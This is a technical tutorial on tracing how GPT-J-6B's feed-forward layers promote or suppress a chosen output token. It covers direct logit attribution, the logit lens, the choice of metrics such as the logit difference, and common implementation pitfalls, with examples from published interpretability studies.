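# Tracing how GPT-J-6B's feed-forward layers promote or suppress a chosen output token

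## How GPT-J's feed-forward layers affect the next token

GPT-J-6B is an open language model with about six billion parameters, which the research collective EleutherAI released in June 2021. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It is a transformer with a stack of 28 near-identical layers. Each contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN), which processes each position separately. Every feed-forward layer adds a vector to the running state from which the model computes its output, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. By tracking these additions, one can work out which layers raised the score of a chosen output token, the target token, and which lowered it.

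### The model, and why researchers still use it

Ben Wang wrote GPT-J's code and Aran Komatsuzaki planned the project. In the release post, Komatsuzaki called GPT-J the best publicly available transformer language model on tasks attempted without worked examples. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, put it roughly on par with Curie, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-J got 69.7% right, against 70.3% for the GPT-3 of similar size and 76.2% for the largest GPT-3, according to Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-J 6B*.

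GPT-J-6B is a weak model by present standards, and its factual recall is limited. When *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 10,000 real-world facts, its top choice was correct for 26.4% of them.

Interpretability researchers took up GPT-J because they could inspect its weights. Anyone can download them under the Apache 2.0 licence, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. EleutherAI also built and documented the training text, a collection called the Pile. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-J* documentation, the model should fit on a single 16 GB graphics card when it is only generating text. Meng and colleagues published layer-by-layer measurements on GPT-J and edited thousands of facts in its weights, so anyone who measures the model today has earlier results to compare with. Newer open models such as Llama 3.1 are much better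 at most things, but they don't have those earlier results.

### One token position, from embedding to probability

One example prompt, from Meng and colleagues, is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with "basketball" as the target token. GPT-J keeps a separate running vector for every token in the prompt. It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, "of", so the trace follows that vector.

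It starts as the embedding of "of", a list of 4,096 numbers from a lookup table. Call it h(0). GPT-J adds no information about word order here, because its position signal acts only inside the attention layers. Each of the 28 layers then updates the vector by addition:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the attention layer in layer l, and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward layer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Since every update is an addition, the final state is a plain sum:

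h(28) = h(0) + [a(1) + … + a(28)] + [m(1) + … + m(28)]

Each layer adds its output to those of earlier layers without overwriting them. A later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output by adding the opposite vector, but both terms remain in the sum.

After layer 28 comes a final normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each of the 4,096 numbers. The model next takes the dot product of the result with one vector per token in its vocabulary, the token's output vector, and adds a bias. That gives the token's logit, its raw score. Writing w(t) for the output vector of token t, b(t) for its bias and N for the final normalisation:

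logit(t) = w(t) · N(h(28)) + b(t)

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the vocabulary.

Two details here are easy to get wrong, and both show up in the PyTorch code that Hugging Face distributes and in the model's configuration. First, the output matrix is separate from the embedding table. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both jobs, so code written for GPT-2 can fetch a token's vector from either place. In GPT-J the same shortcut fetches the wrong vector and gives meaningless contributions. Second, the output matrix has a bias. Many published equations, including the ones in Meng and colleagues, leave out both this bias and the final normalisation for simplicity. Anyone who wants the layer contributions to add up to the model's actual logit has to put them back. (The matrix also has 50,400 rows for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.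 The other 143 are padding, there for efficiency on Google's TPU chips.)

Each GPT-J layer also departs from the usual design by running attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel. It normalises h(l−1) once, feeds the same normalised vector to both, and then adds both outputs to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which the model adds the attention layer's output to the residual stream and the feed-forward layer then works on the sum. GPT-2 follows that design.

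GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel for speed. When a model is split over many chips, the chips have to pool their partial results each time something is added to the residual stream. Running the two in parallel reduces this from two pooling steps per layer to one. According to *GPT NeoX 20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's next and larger model, this raised training throughput by 15% in the codebase behind GPT-J, with comparable loss early in training.

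Because of the parallel design, the feed-forward layer in layer 10 computes its output without the information that the attention layer in layer 10 brings to the last position. The first feed-forward layer that can respond to that information is in layer 11. The feed-forward layer in layer 1 receives only the current token's embedding, so m(1) at "of" is the same vector in every prompt that ends in "of". It can favour words that tend to follow "of", but it can't use an earlier mention of Michael Jordan to favour "basketball". The attention output of layer 28, the last layer, goes straight to the final normalisation, and no feed-forward layer processes it. None of this holds for GPT-2, which is one reason not to apply GPT-2 results to GPT-J layer by layer.

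### A feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

Inside a feed-forward layer, the normalised input x first goes through a matrix that turns its 4,096 numbers into 16,384. Each of these passes through a fixed nonlinear function called GELU, and a second matrix brings the result back down to 4,096. The 16,384 hidden units are the layer's neurons. (The configuration leaves this size unset, which the code interprets as four times 4,096. The model card has the same number.) One can rewrite the whole computation, with no approximation, as

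m(l) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄v₁₆₃₈₄ + bias

where vᵢ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron i, and cᵢ is a single number, the neuron's coefficient, which depends on the input:

cᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x + βᵢ)

The vector kᵢ and the offset βᵢ are also fixed after training, so only the coefficients change from prompt to prompt. The 28 layers have 458,752 neurons in total, with about 3.76 billion weights, or 62% of the model's parameters.

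If we ignore the final normalisation, neuron i adds cᵢ × (w(t) · vᵢ) to the logit of the target token t. The neuron promotes the token if this contribution is positive and suppresses it if it is negative. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits the product in the same way, into a static score w(t) · vᵢ and a coefficient cᵢ that depends on the prompt. For example, if a neuron's vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the output vector of "basketball", the neuron adds 1.5 to that token's logit when its coefficient is 3 and nothing when its coefficient is 0.

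The coefficient can also be negative. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, but for moderately negative inputs its output dips to about −0.17. So a neuron whose vector favours "basketball" can slightly suppress it on some prompts. This can't happen in models that use the older ReLU function, which never goes below zero.

A feed-forward layer's contribution is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus the contribution from its bias. Large positive and negative terms can cancel, leaving a total near zero, so some analyses also report the maximum, minimum and mean over neurons.

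Promotion and suppression here refer to changes in a token's logit, and its probability may not change in the same direction. Geva and colleagues treat the softmax denominator as a constant, in which case a positive score always raises the token's probability. But the denominator changes whenever a layer changes the logits. For example, a layer that adds 1 to the logit of "basketball" and 2 to the logit of every other token promotes "basketball" by the definition above but makes it less likely.

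### The key-value account

The sum over neurons follows from algebra and holds for any feed-forward layer of this form. Whether the individual neurons mean anything is an empirical question. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that they do, with kᵢ acting as a key that matches some pattern in the input and vᵢ as the associated value, which favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

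They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, not on GPT-J. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as fragments ending in the same word. From layer 10 upwards, they more often involved a shared topic, such as television shows.

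The evidence for the value half of the proposal was weaker. The researchers checked whether the token that a neuron's value vector ranks highest was the actual next token in the fragment that activated the neuron most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, and the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the value vectors certainly carry some information about the next token, and requiring an exact match on one token out of roughly 270,000 is a strict test. Still, the results don't support treating each neuron as a stored fact with its answer attached. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

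The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues made a looser claim, that value vectors promote concepts rather than particular next tokens. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each sampled value vector ranks highest. In GPT-2 they could assign 37% of these tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55% and 23%. Whole-layer outputs were much harder to interpret. In GPT-2, only 12% of their top tokens belonged to a concept, excluding stopwords and punctuation. So listing the top tokens of a whole layer's output is probably a poor way to find out what the layer does, even though its contribution to one chosen token is well defined.

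Researchers have since put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, hoping these would be easier to interpret than neurons. In recent comparisons, neurons have done about as well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a standard set of benchmarks across five models, again without GPT-J, and found similar scores. In one test, a simple classifier has to detect a property such as sentiment from a few features. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846. But a randomly initialised model scored 0.798, which suggests that this test doesn't separate good features from bad ones very well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora,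 Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of autoencoders, and introduced a method for tracing a model's computations through neurons. Working at the level of neurons is therefore still a reasonable choice in 2026.

### Three kinds of measurement

There are three main ways to find out which feed-forward layers promote or suppress a target token.

- **Working back from the score:** run the model once, take the target token's logit, and split it into the amounts that the embedding, each attention layer and each feed-forward layer added to it.
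- **Restoring activations after corruption:** damage part of the prompt's representation so that the model loses the answer, put back one saved activation from the undamaged run, and measure how much of the target token's probability returns.
- **Switching parts off:** remove a layer's or neuron's output during an otherwise normal run, or replace it with an average, and see how the prediction changes.

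Working back from the score, restoring layers and switching layers off measure different effects, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, the feed-forward layers at the position of "Jordan" add nothing directly to the logit of "basketball", because the model computes that logit from the vector at "of". Working back from the score therefore gives them exactly zero if it counts only direct contributions. But a later attention layer may carry information from them to "of", in which case restoring them or switching them off could change the prediction a great deal.

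"Causal tracing" strictly means restoring activations after corruption. The method is best known from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the 2022 paper in which Meng and colleagues used it to argue that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network are decisive for recalling facts. Some people use the term loosely for all three methods, so it is worth checking whether a plot labelled "causal tracing" comes from restoring activations after corruption. If it doesn't, the curve probably shows direct contributions to a logit rather than the effects of an experimental intervention.

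## Choosing the target token, the position and the unit of measurement

Before measuring any layer, researchers have to choose the token to score, the position in the prompt, the number of prompts and the unit of measurement. These choices can change the shape of a layer curve (a plot of contribution or effect against layer number) even though the model's computation stays the same.

### A target that is one token

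GPT-J scores single tokens, so the target has to be one entry in its vocabulary. The model uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which normally attaches a space to the word after it, so " basketball" and "basketball" are different targets. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the natural continuation is " basketball", with the leading space. Choosing "basketball" instead measures how strongly each layer favours the run-together text "ofbasketball". This mistake doesn't cause an error in the code, and the resulting curve may look plausible.

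A space at the end of the prompt causes the opposite problem. The tokenizer turns it into a separate token, so the last position is the space instead of "of", and the right target is the version without a leading space.

Numbers are a common case in which the answer may not be a single token. GPT-J has a single token for every integer from 0 to 361 when a space comes first, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), but its tokenizer splits large integers into several tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore use only problems with single-token answers, as do Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. This restriction can shrink a sample a lot. When Kumar and colleagues required a single-token answer in all three models they studied, all 10,000 addition problems qualified but only 3,023 multiplication problems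 did.

If the tokenizer splits the answer into several tokens, the simplest fix is to pick another example. Another option is to measure only the first token, but the result then covers every answer that starts with that token. For "San Francisco", the first token is " San", so a layer that promotes "San Diego" gets the same score.

Scoring the whole answer takes one prediction per piece, each made at its own position with the earlier pieces already in the prompt. The log-probabilities of the pieces add up to the log-probability of the answer, but their logits do not. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that the published evaluation of DoLa, a method that contrasts a model's layers to make its answers more truthful, summed logit-like scores as if they were log-probabilities. All the scores were positive, so longer answers got higher totals. Adding a constant to the logits changed the score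 on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark.

Sometimes several tokens express the same answer. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" before comparing them with the negative answers. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages the logits over a set of words. The average logit is more convenient for tracing layers because, once the final normalisation is accounted for, it splits exactly into a sum of layer contributions, while the logarithm of a summed probability does not.

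### The last prompt token or the last subject token

Direct contributions have to be measured at the last prompt token, "of" in the example. The other common choice is the last token of the subject's name, "Jordan". According to earlier work summarised in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), this position matters because early feed-forward layers add related attributes to the subject's vector, and later attention layers select the right one and carry it to the last position. The layers at "Jordan" contribute nothing directly, so measuring their importance requires an intervention.

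One can still take the dot product of the vector at "Jordan" with the output vector of " basketball". But the model uses the vector at "Jordan" to predict the next word, so the result is at best a hint about what information the vector contains.

GPT-J does different parts of an addition at the number tokens and at the last token. For prompts of the form "a + b =", Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 10 to 15, move information about the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 15 to 19 at that token then combine it into a representation of the sum, and feed-forward layers 20 to 28 turn this into logits for the answer. A measurement of direct contributions at the last token should therefore mostly pick up the layers from 20 onwards, and would miss much of what layers 15 to 19 do and everything that happens at the number tokens.

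The subject's name shouldn't contain the target, because the overlap can raise the target's score at the subject position. "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" meet this condition. Ortu and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google". In early layers, the factual answer scored highest at the subject position. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced this result but traced it to the choice of prompts. More than half were about vehicles or computers, and product names like "Nintendo DS Lite" contain the company the model has to name. On arts and entertainment prompts, the factual answer was not strong at the subject position.

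### One prompt or many

One prompt is enough to explain a single prediction, but any claim about how GPT-J recalls athletes' sports needs many prompts with the same structure. Because names differ in token length, positions in these prompts have to be matched by role, such as the last subject token or the last prompt token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by building 145 pairs of factual prompts, with both prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens.

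Another useful check is whether the model actually gives the target as its answer. Ortu and colleagues said that the model completes their prompts correctly, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the fact was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. An average over such a set mixes successful and failed recall. The check matters even more for GPT-J, whose top choice was right for only about a quarter of the facts that Meng and colleagues tested. Failures can be worth studying, but they should be analyzed separately.

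Averages can also hide differences between prompts. A layer that adds 2 to the target's logit on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has a mean contribution of zero, so a curve of means should include a measure of spread. An average over one prompt template may not hold for another. GPT-2 small chose the fact over the copied answer on 5% of the "Redefine" prompts, but on 49.8% when Dotsinski and colleagues rephrased the second sentence as a question.

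### Logit, probability and log-probability

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the target's logit and leaves all other logits unchanged. This multiplies the odds of the target, p/(1 − p), by e², or about 7.4. The effect on its probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
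| 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.006 | +1.99 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.57 | +2 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.009 | +0.01 | +2 |

Equal increases in a token's logit can raise its probability by very different amounts, so a layer curve can peak at layers that do nothing special. If five consecutive layers each add 2 to the target's logit, starting from a probability of 0.0025, the probability rises by 1.6, 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. The third and fourth layers look decisive on a plot only because of what the earlier layers had already added. If the layers had come in a different order, different ones would have received the credit.

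A second weakness of probability is that it can't go below zero, so it can miss suppression when the token's probability is already low. Zhang and Nanda found this with GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the score of the right name. In the corrupted run the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability measure missed one of the two heads. With a harsher corruption that left a probability of 0.0005, it missed both. The logit difference, explained in the next part, detected both heads in each case. The same limit on probability applies when measuring a feed-forward layer.

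Dividing by a small probability is even worse. On arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda recomputed a measure from an earlier study that includes the relative change in the answer's probability, and found a very sharp peak across the feed-forward layers. Much of that sharpness arose because the measure divides by the answer's probability in the corrupted run, which was usually tiny.

Log-probability avoids the first of these problems when the target is unlikely, as the table shows, but it barely changes once the target is likely. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by 9.2 over the same range. Log-probability also rises when a layer lowers the target's competitors, so it can't distinguish promoting the target from suppressing other tokens. Researchers still use it, for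 example to rank individual neurons.

The raw logit has neither the floor nor the flattening, and it is the only one of these units that splits into a sum over layers. However, its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by e, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. A layer that raises every logit equally therefore promotes no token, although measured in raw logits it appears to promote all of them. Subtracting each layer's average contribution over the vocabulary from its contribution to the target token fixes this particular case.

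### Comparing the target with a rival

Subtracting the average doesn't help with a layer that raises the logits of all sports. Such a layer has worked out that a sport comes next, but has nothing to do with which one Jordan played. The usual solution is to choose a rival token, say " football", and measure the logit difference:

logit(target) − logit(rival) = log(p(target) / p(rival))

The softmax denominator cancels in the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, as does anything a layer adds equally to both logits. If w(t) and w(r) are the output vectors of the target and the rival, and m(l) is the output of feed-forward layer l, then the layer contributes (w(t) − w(r)) · m(l) to the difference, ignoring the final normalisation. So the difference still splits into a sum over layers.

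*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Neither word is likely, and a layer could raise the logit of "has" simply because a verb fits there. Using the difference removes most of that shared effect and leaves the choice between singular and plural. Ferrando and colleagues traced the difference layer by layer to the input words and found that the model relied on "report", the grammatical subject, even though "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

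The choice of rival determines what the curve measures. With " football" as the rival, it shows which layers favour Jordan's sport over another sport. With " the", it would mostly show which layers favour a sport over a function word. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number mentioned in the prompt pulls a model's answer towards it, and uses the option matching that number as the rival to the correct answer.

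A logit difference can rise because the target goes up or because the rival goes down, and the difference alone doesn't show which. For example, Ortu and colleagues took each attention and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small and subtracted its contribution to the factual answer (such as "Apple") from its contribution to the copied one (such as "Google"). The difference was close to zero in the first five layers. Most later layers favoured the copied answer, and attention layers generally had larger effects than feed-forward layers (up to about 1.3 against 0.7 in the reproduction by Dotsinski and colleagues).

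Two attention heads, one in layer 11 and one in layer 12, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions in favour of the fact, "Apple" in this example. They did so mostly by suppressing the copied answer, "Google". Each head contributed about −1.1 to the logit of "Google", and neither particularly raised the logit of "Apple". The difference between the two logits could look the same if the heads were recalling "Apple", so it is best to plot the target's and the rival's contributions separately as well as their difference.

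A large logit difference doesn't make the target likely, either. On Zhang and Nanda's paired factual prompts, GPT-J's average logit difference was 7.36, which corresponds to odds of about 1,600 to 1 for the right answer over the rival. But the right answer's average probability was 50.1%, because much of the remaining probability was on other tokens.

### Which unit to use

The unit can also change which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens. When they swapped the subject for another, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they added noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. They saw the same tendency in GPT-J. Some of the apparent concentration at the last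 subject token therefore comes from measuring in probability.

Recent advice is mostly to trace components with the logit difference and use probability as a supplement. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) use the logit difference to follow how a preference for the right answer builds across layers. They use the probability gap between the model's answer and the right answer to show how far the right answer trails at the output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the logit difference when both answers are single tokens and a probability difference otherwise. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds a probability difference for tasks where other tokens take much of the probability, which the logit difference between two tokens doesn't show.

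Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures, because this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. For GPT-J, a sensible default is to plot each layer's contribution to the target token's logit and to the difference between that logit and a rival token's, and to report the target's final probability separately.

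## Working back from the token's score to each layer's contribution

GPT-J computes the logit of " basketball" from its final state at the token "of", which is a sum of 57 vectors: the embedding, 28 attention outputs and 28 feed-forward outputs. One can split the logit into 57 numbers, one per vector, plus a constant. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, and recent papers often cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for it.

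### Splitting the logit into a sum

If the model took the dot product of the final state with the token's output vector straight away, the split would be immediate, because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. But the final normalisation comes in between:

N(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ + β

Here mean(h) and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 4,096 numbers in h, γ and β are the learned scale and offset, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

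Most of this formula is easy to break down by vector. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring each of the 57 vectors and adding them up gives the same result as centring the total. Multiplying by γ works the same way, and β is a constant. Dividing by σ is harder to break down because σ depends on all 57 vectors together, so a vector's share of σ can't be calculated from that vector alone.

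The usual solution is to run the model, record the σ that it actually produced, and treat it as a fixed number. Each component c then has a definite contribution:

contribution of c = w(t) · [γ ⊙ (c − mean(c))] / σ

logit(t) = sum of the 57 contributions + w(t) · β + b(t)

The second equation is exact for that run. It becomes an approximation only when someone reads a contribution as how much the logit would change without that component, because removing a component changes σ, which rescales all the other contributions.

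Multiplying w(t) by γ entry by entry and subtracting the mean of the result gives a new vector, u(t). The contribution of c is then u(t) · c / σ, so u(t) only has to be computed once per target token for all 57 dot products. To compare the target with a rival r, u(t) is replaced by u(t) − u(r). A course page from the Bau Lab also describes folding the normalisation's weights into the next matrix, and gives this as a reason to ignore the normalisation when building intuition. Measurements still need the division by σ, because σ differs between prompts and contributions are not comparable without it.

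The method measures only what a component adds directly to the token's score. The component's effect through later layers can have the opposite sign, as *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) found for a feed-forward layer in Qwen2.5 and an attention layer in Llama 3.2.

### The steps for GPT-J

1. Run the prompt and save, at the last position, the embedding and the output of every attention and feed-forward layer. In Hugging Face's code these outputs go into the residual stream unchanged, so they are the right vectors to save.
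2. Add the 57 vectors to get the final state before normalisation, and compute its σ. The model's small stabilising constant, which it adds to the variance before taking the square root, belongs in this calculation.
3. Build u(t) from the target's row of the output matrix and from γ.
4. Take the dot product of u(t) with each saved vector and divide by σ.
5. Compute the constant w(t) · β + b(t) and list it separately.
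6. Add everything up and compare the total with the logit that the model produced.

In step 2, the code can return a list of 29 hidden states, containing the embedding, the state after each layer except the last, and the state after the final normalisation. The last entry is easy to mistake for the last layer's unnormalised output, and normalising it again gives wrong values. Rana (2026) reran every experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after finding several errors in the first version, including a final normalisation applied twice at the last layer.

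Another common mistake is to pass each layer's output through the final normalisation separately. This divides the output by its own standard deviation instead of the final state's, so an output a hundred times smaller than another can appear to contribute just as much. In GPT-J it also adds the offset β 57 times, once for each component.

GPT-J's attention layers have no output bias, but every feed-forward layer has one. Listing the bias's contribution separately is useful because the layer adds the same bias vector for every prompt, so the vector can't reflect anything about Michael Jordan. The constant in step 5 doesn't depend on the prompt and belongs to no layer, but it can still affect a comparison between two tokens because each token has its own constant.

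The check in step 6 catches most of these errors. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a similar sum in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, used to measure the model's movement along an internal direction linked to refusals. The parts added up to 3.05 times the true value because the original calculation left out the normalisation that OLMo-3 applies to each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. With the normalisation included, the ratio was 0.9999. GPT-J normalises only the inputs to its layers, so it doesn't have this problem, but using the embedding table in place of the output matrix or forgetting a bias would also produce a sum that doesn't match the true value.

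For GPT-J, the absolute difference between the total and the logit is a better check than their ratio, because a logit can be close to zero. Rounding also matters. When Rana ran Qwen2.5 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next-token probabilities for the same prompt differed between batches by a median of 0.003, and once by 0.18. Rana ran the checks in 32-bit precision, which for GPT-J takes about 24 GB for the weights alone. An exact match doesn't rule out every mistake, since the total stays the same if the code swaps the labels of two layers.

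### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. They are not measurements of GPT-J.

| Component | Contribution to the logit of " basketball" |
|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.5 |
| All attention layers together | +3.0 |
| Feed-forward layers 1–20 together | +2.0 |
| Feed-forward layer 21 | +4.0 |
| Feed-forward layers 22–26 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer 27 | +1.5 |
| Feed-forward layer 28 | −3.0 |
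| Constant terms | 0 |
| **Total** | **8.0** |

Layer 21 promotes the token most strongly and layer 28 suppresses it. A layer's contribution can't be meaningfully stated as a share of the logit, such as half for layer 21, because the zero point of raw logits is arbitrary. The sum also includes negative terms, so the positive shares here would total more than 100%.

Suppose the only other token with a significant probability is " football", with a logit of 7.0. The probability of " basketball" is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Without layer 28's contribution of −3.0, the logit of " basketball" would be 11.0, and its probability would be 0.98 if the logit of " football" stayed at 7.0.

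But layer 28 may well change the rival's logit too. If it also contributes −3.0 to " football", then without it the logits would be 11.0 for " basketball" and 10.0 for " football", and the probability of " basketball" would still be 0.73. If it contributes −5.0 to " football", the logits without it would be 11.0 and 12.0, and the probability of " basketball" would be 0.27. In that case layer 28 suppresses " basketball" by the definition used here, even though it raises the token's probability from 0.27 to 0.73.

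Removing a layer can also change the normalisation's divisor, σ, which rescales the remaining contributions. Suppose that layer 28 adds nothing to the logit for " football", but that σ would be a tenth smaller without the layer's output. The remaining contributions would then all grow by a factor of 1/0.9, giving logits of 12.2 and 7.8 and raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99. The difference is small here, but some neurons affect the output mainly by changing σ.

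### Reading a provisional prediction after every layer

The logit lens is a closely related method that shows what the model would predict if its computation stopped after a given layer. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the state after layer l:

lens(l, t) = w(t) · N(h(l)) + b(t)

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and from about the middle onwards the top guess was often close to the final one. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was at first "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive". In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word appeared only in the very last layers.

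This method isn't guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, but applying the output matrix to its intermediate states would then give meaningless results. Transformers tend not to do this because each layer adds to the running state instead of replacing it. But the assumption that intermediate states are already in the format of the final one can fail, particularly in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this as the method's main limitation, and also notes that the lens is correlational, so a token's high score after layer 6 doesn't show that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

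Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct the logit lens, which is brittle for some models, as *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes. The tuned lens learns an adjustment for each layer. Anthropic has since proposed another corrected version, the Jacobian lens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the Jacobian lens ranked the expected tokens around 400th on GPT-2 even in its best setting, while the logit lens ranked them in the single or low double digits. GPT-J is closer in age and design to GPT-2 than to Qwen 3.6, so the logit lens is a reasonable place to start.

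Direct attribution avoids part of the problem because it doesn't treat intermediate states as if they were final. It measures what each output adds to the final state, which is the one the model multiplies by the output matrix. An early layer's contribution is therefore well defined even where its lens reading is meaningless.

It is tempting to read the change in the lens from one layer to the next as that layer's contribution. In the worked example, if the attention layer in layer 28 adds nothing, the score of " basketball" goes from 11.0 after layer 27 to 8.0 after layer 28, and the drop equals the feed-forward contribution of −3.0. But this holds only if both readings use the final σ. The logit lens uses the σ of each intermediate state, so the actual change is

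lens(l, t) − lens(l−1, t) = u(t) · [a(l) + m(l)] / σ(l) + u(t) · h(l−1) × [1/σ(l) − 1/σ(l−1)]

The first term is the joint contribution of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts, measured on the scale of layer l instead of the final scale. The second is the effect of rescaling everything that earlier layers added. The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose u(t) · h is 40 before a layer and σ is 5, so the lens gives 8, ignoring the constant terms. The layer adds 2 to u(t) · h, but it also adds a large amount in other directions, which raises σ to 6. The lens now gives 42/6, or 7, so its reading fell even though the layer promoted the token.

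The methods can also disagree because researchers usually plot the lens output as the target's probability or rank, and either can get worse when a layer promotes the target but promotes competing tokens more.

The lens is therefore best for finding the layer at which an answer emerges, and direct attribution is best for finding which components raised or lowered its score. The open-source library TransformerLens has functions for both.

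### When models are told to avoid a word

Rana's study of forbidden words used both methods and shows how they can give different results. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and asked for a single word. A second version of each prompt also told the model not to use that word. When the model was at least 80% likely to give the word without the ban, it broke the rule in 44% of its samples. When it was less than 20% likely to give the word, it broke the rule in 5%.

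Rana then compared prompts on which the model obeyed (successes) with those on which it gave the forbidden word as its top choice (failures). Qwen2.5-7B also has 28 layers, and the largest differences were in the last one. For the prompts where the word was at least 80% likely to begin with:

| | Successes (465 prompts) | Failures (438 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 28, contribution to the forbidden word | +9.7 | +12.4 |
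| Attention layer 28, contribution to the forbidden word | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Probability of the word without the ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability of the word with the ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The contributions are from the runs with the ban. Where the answer had several tokens, Rana measured the first.

Attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward layer raised it, in both successes and failures. Most of the gap between the two groups came from the feed-forward layer, which raised the score by 2.8 logits more in failures, while attention lowered it by 0.4 logits less. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups, so the failures don't seem to be simply prompts that favored the word more from the start.

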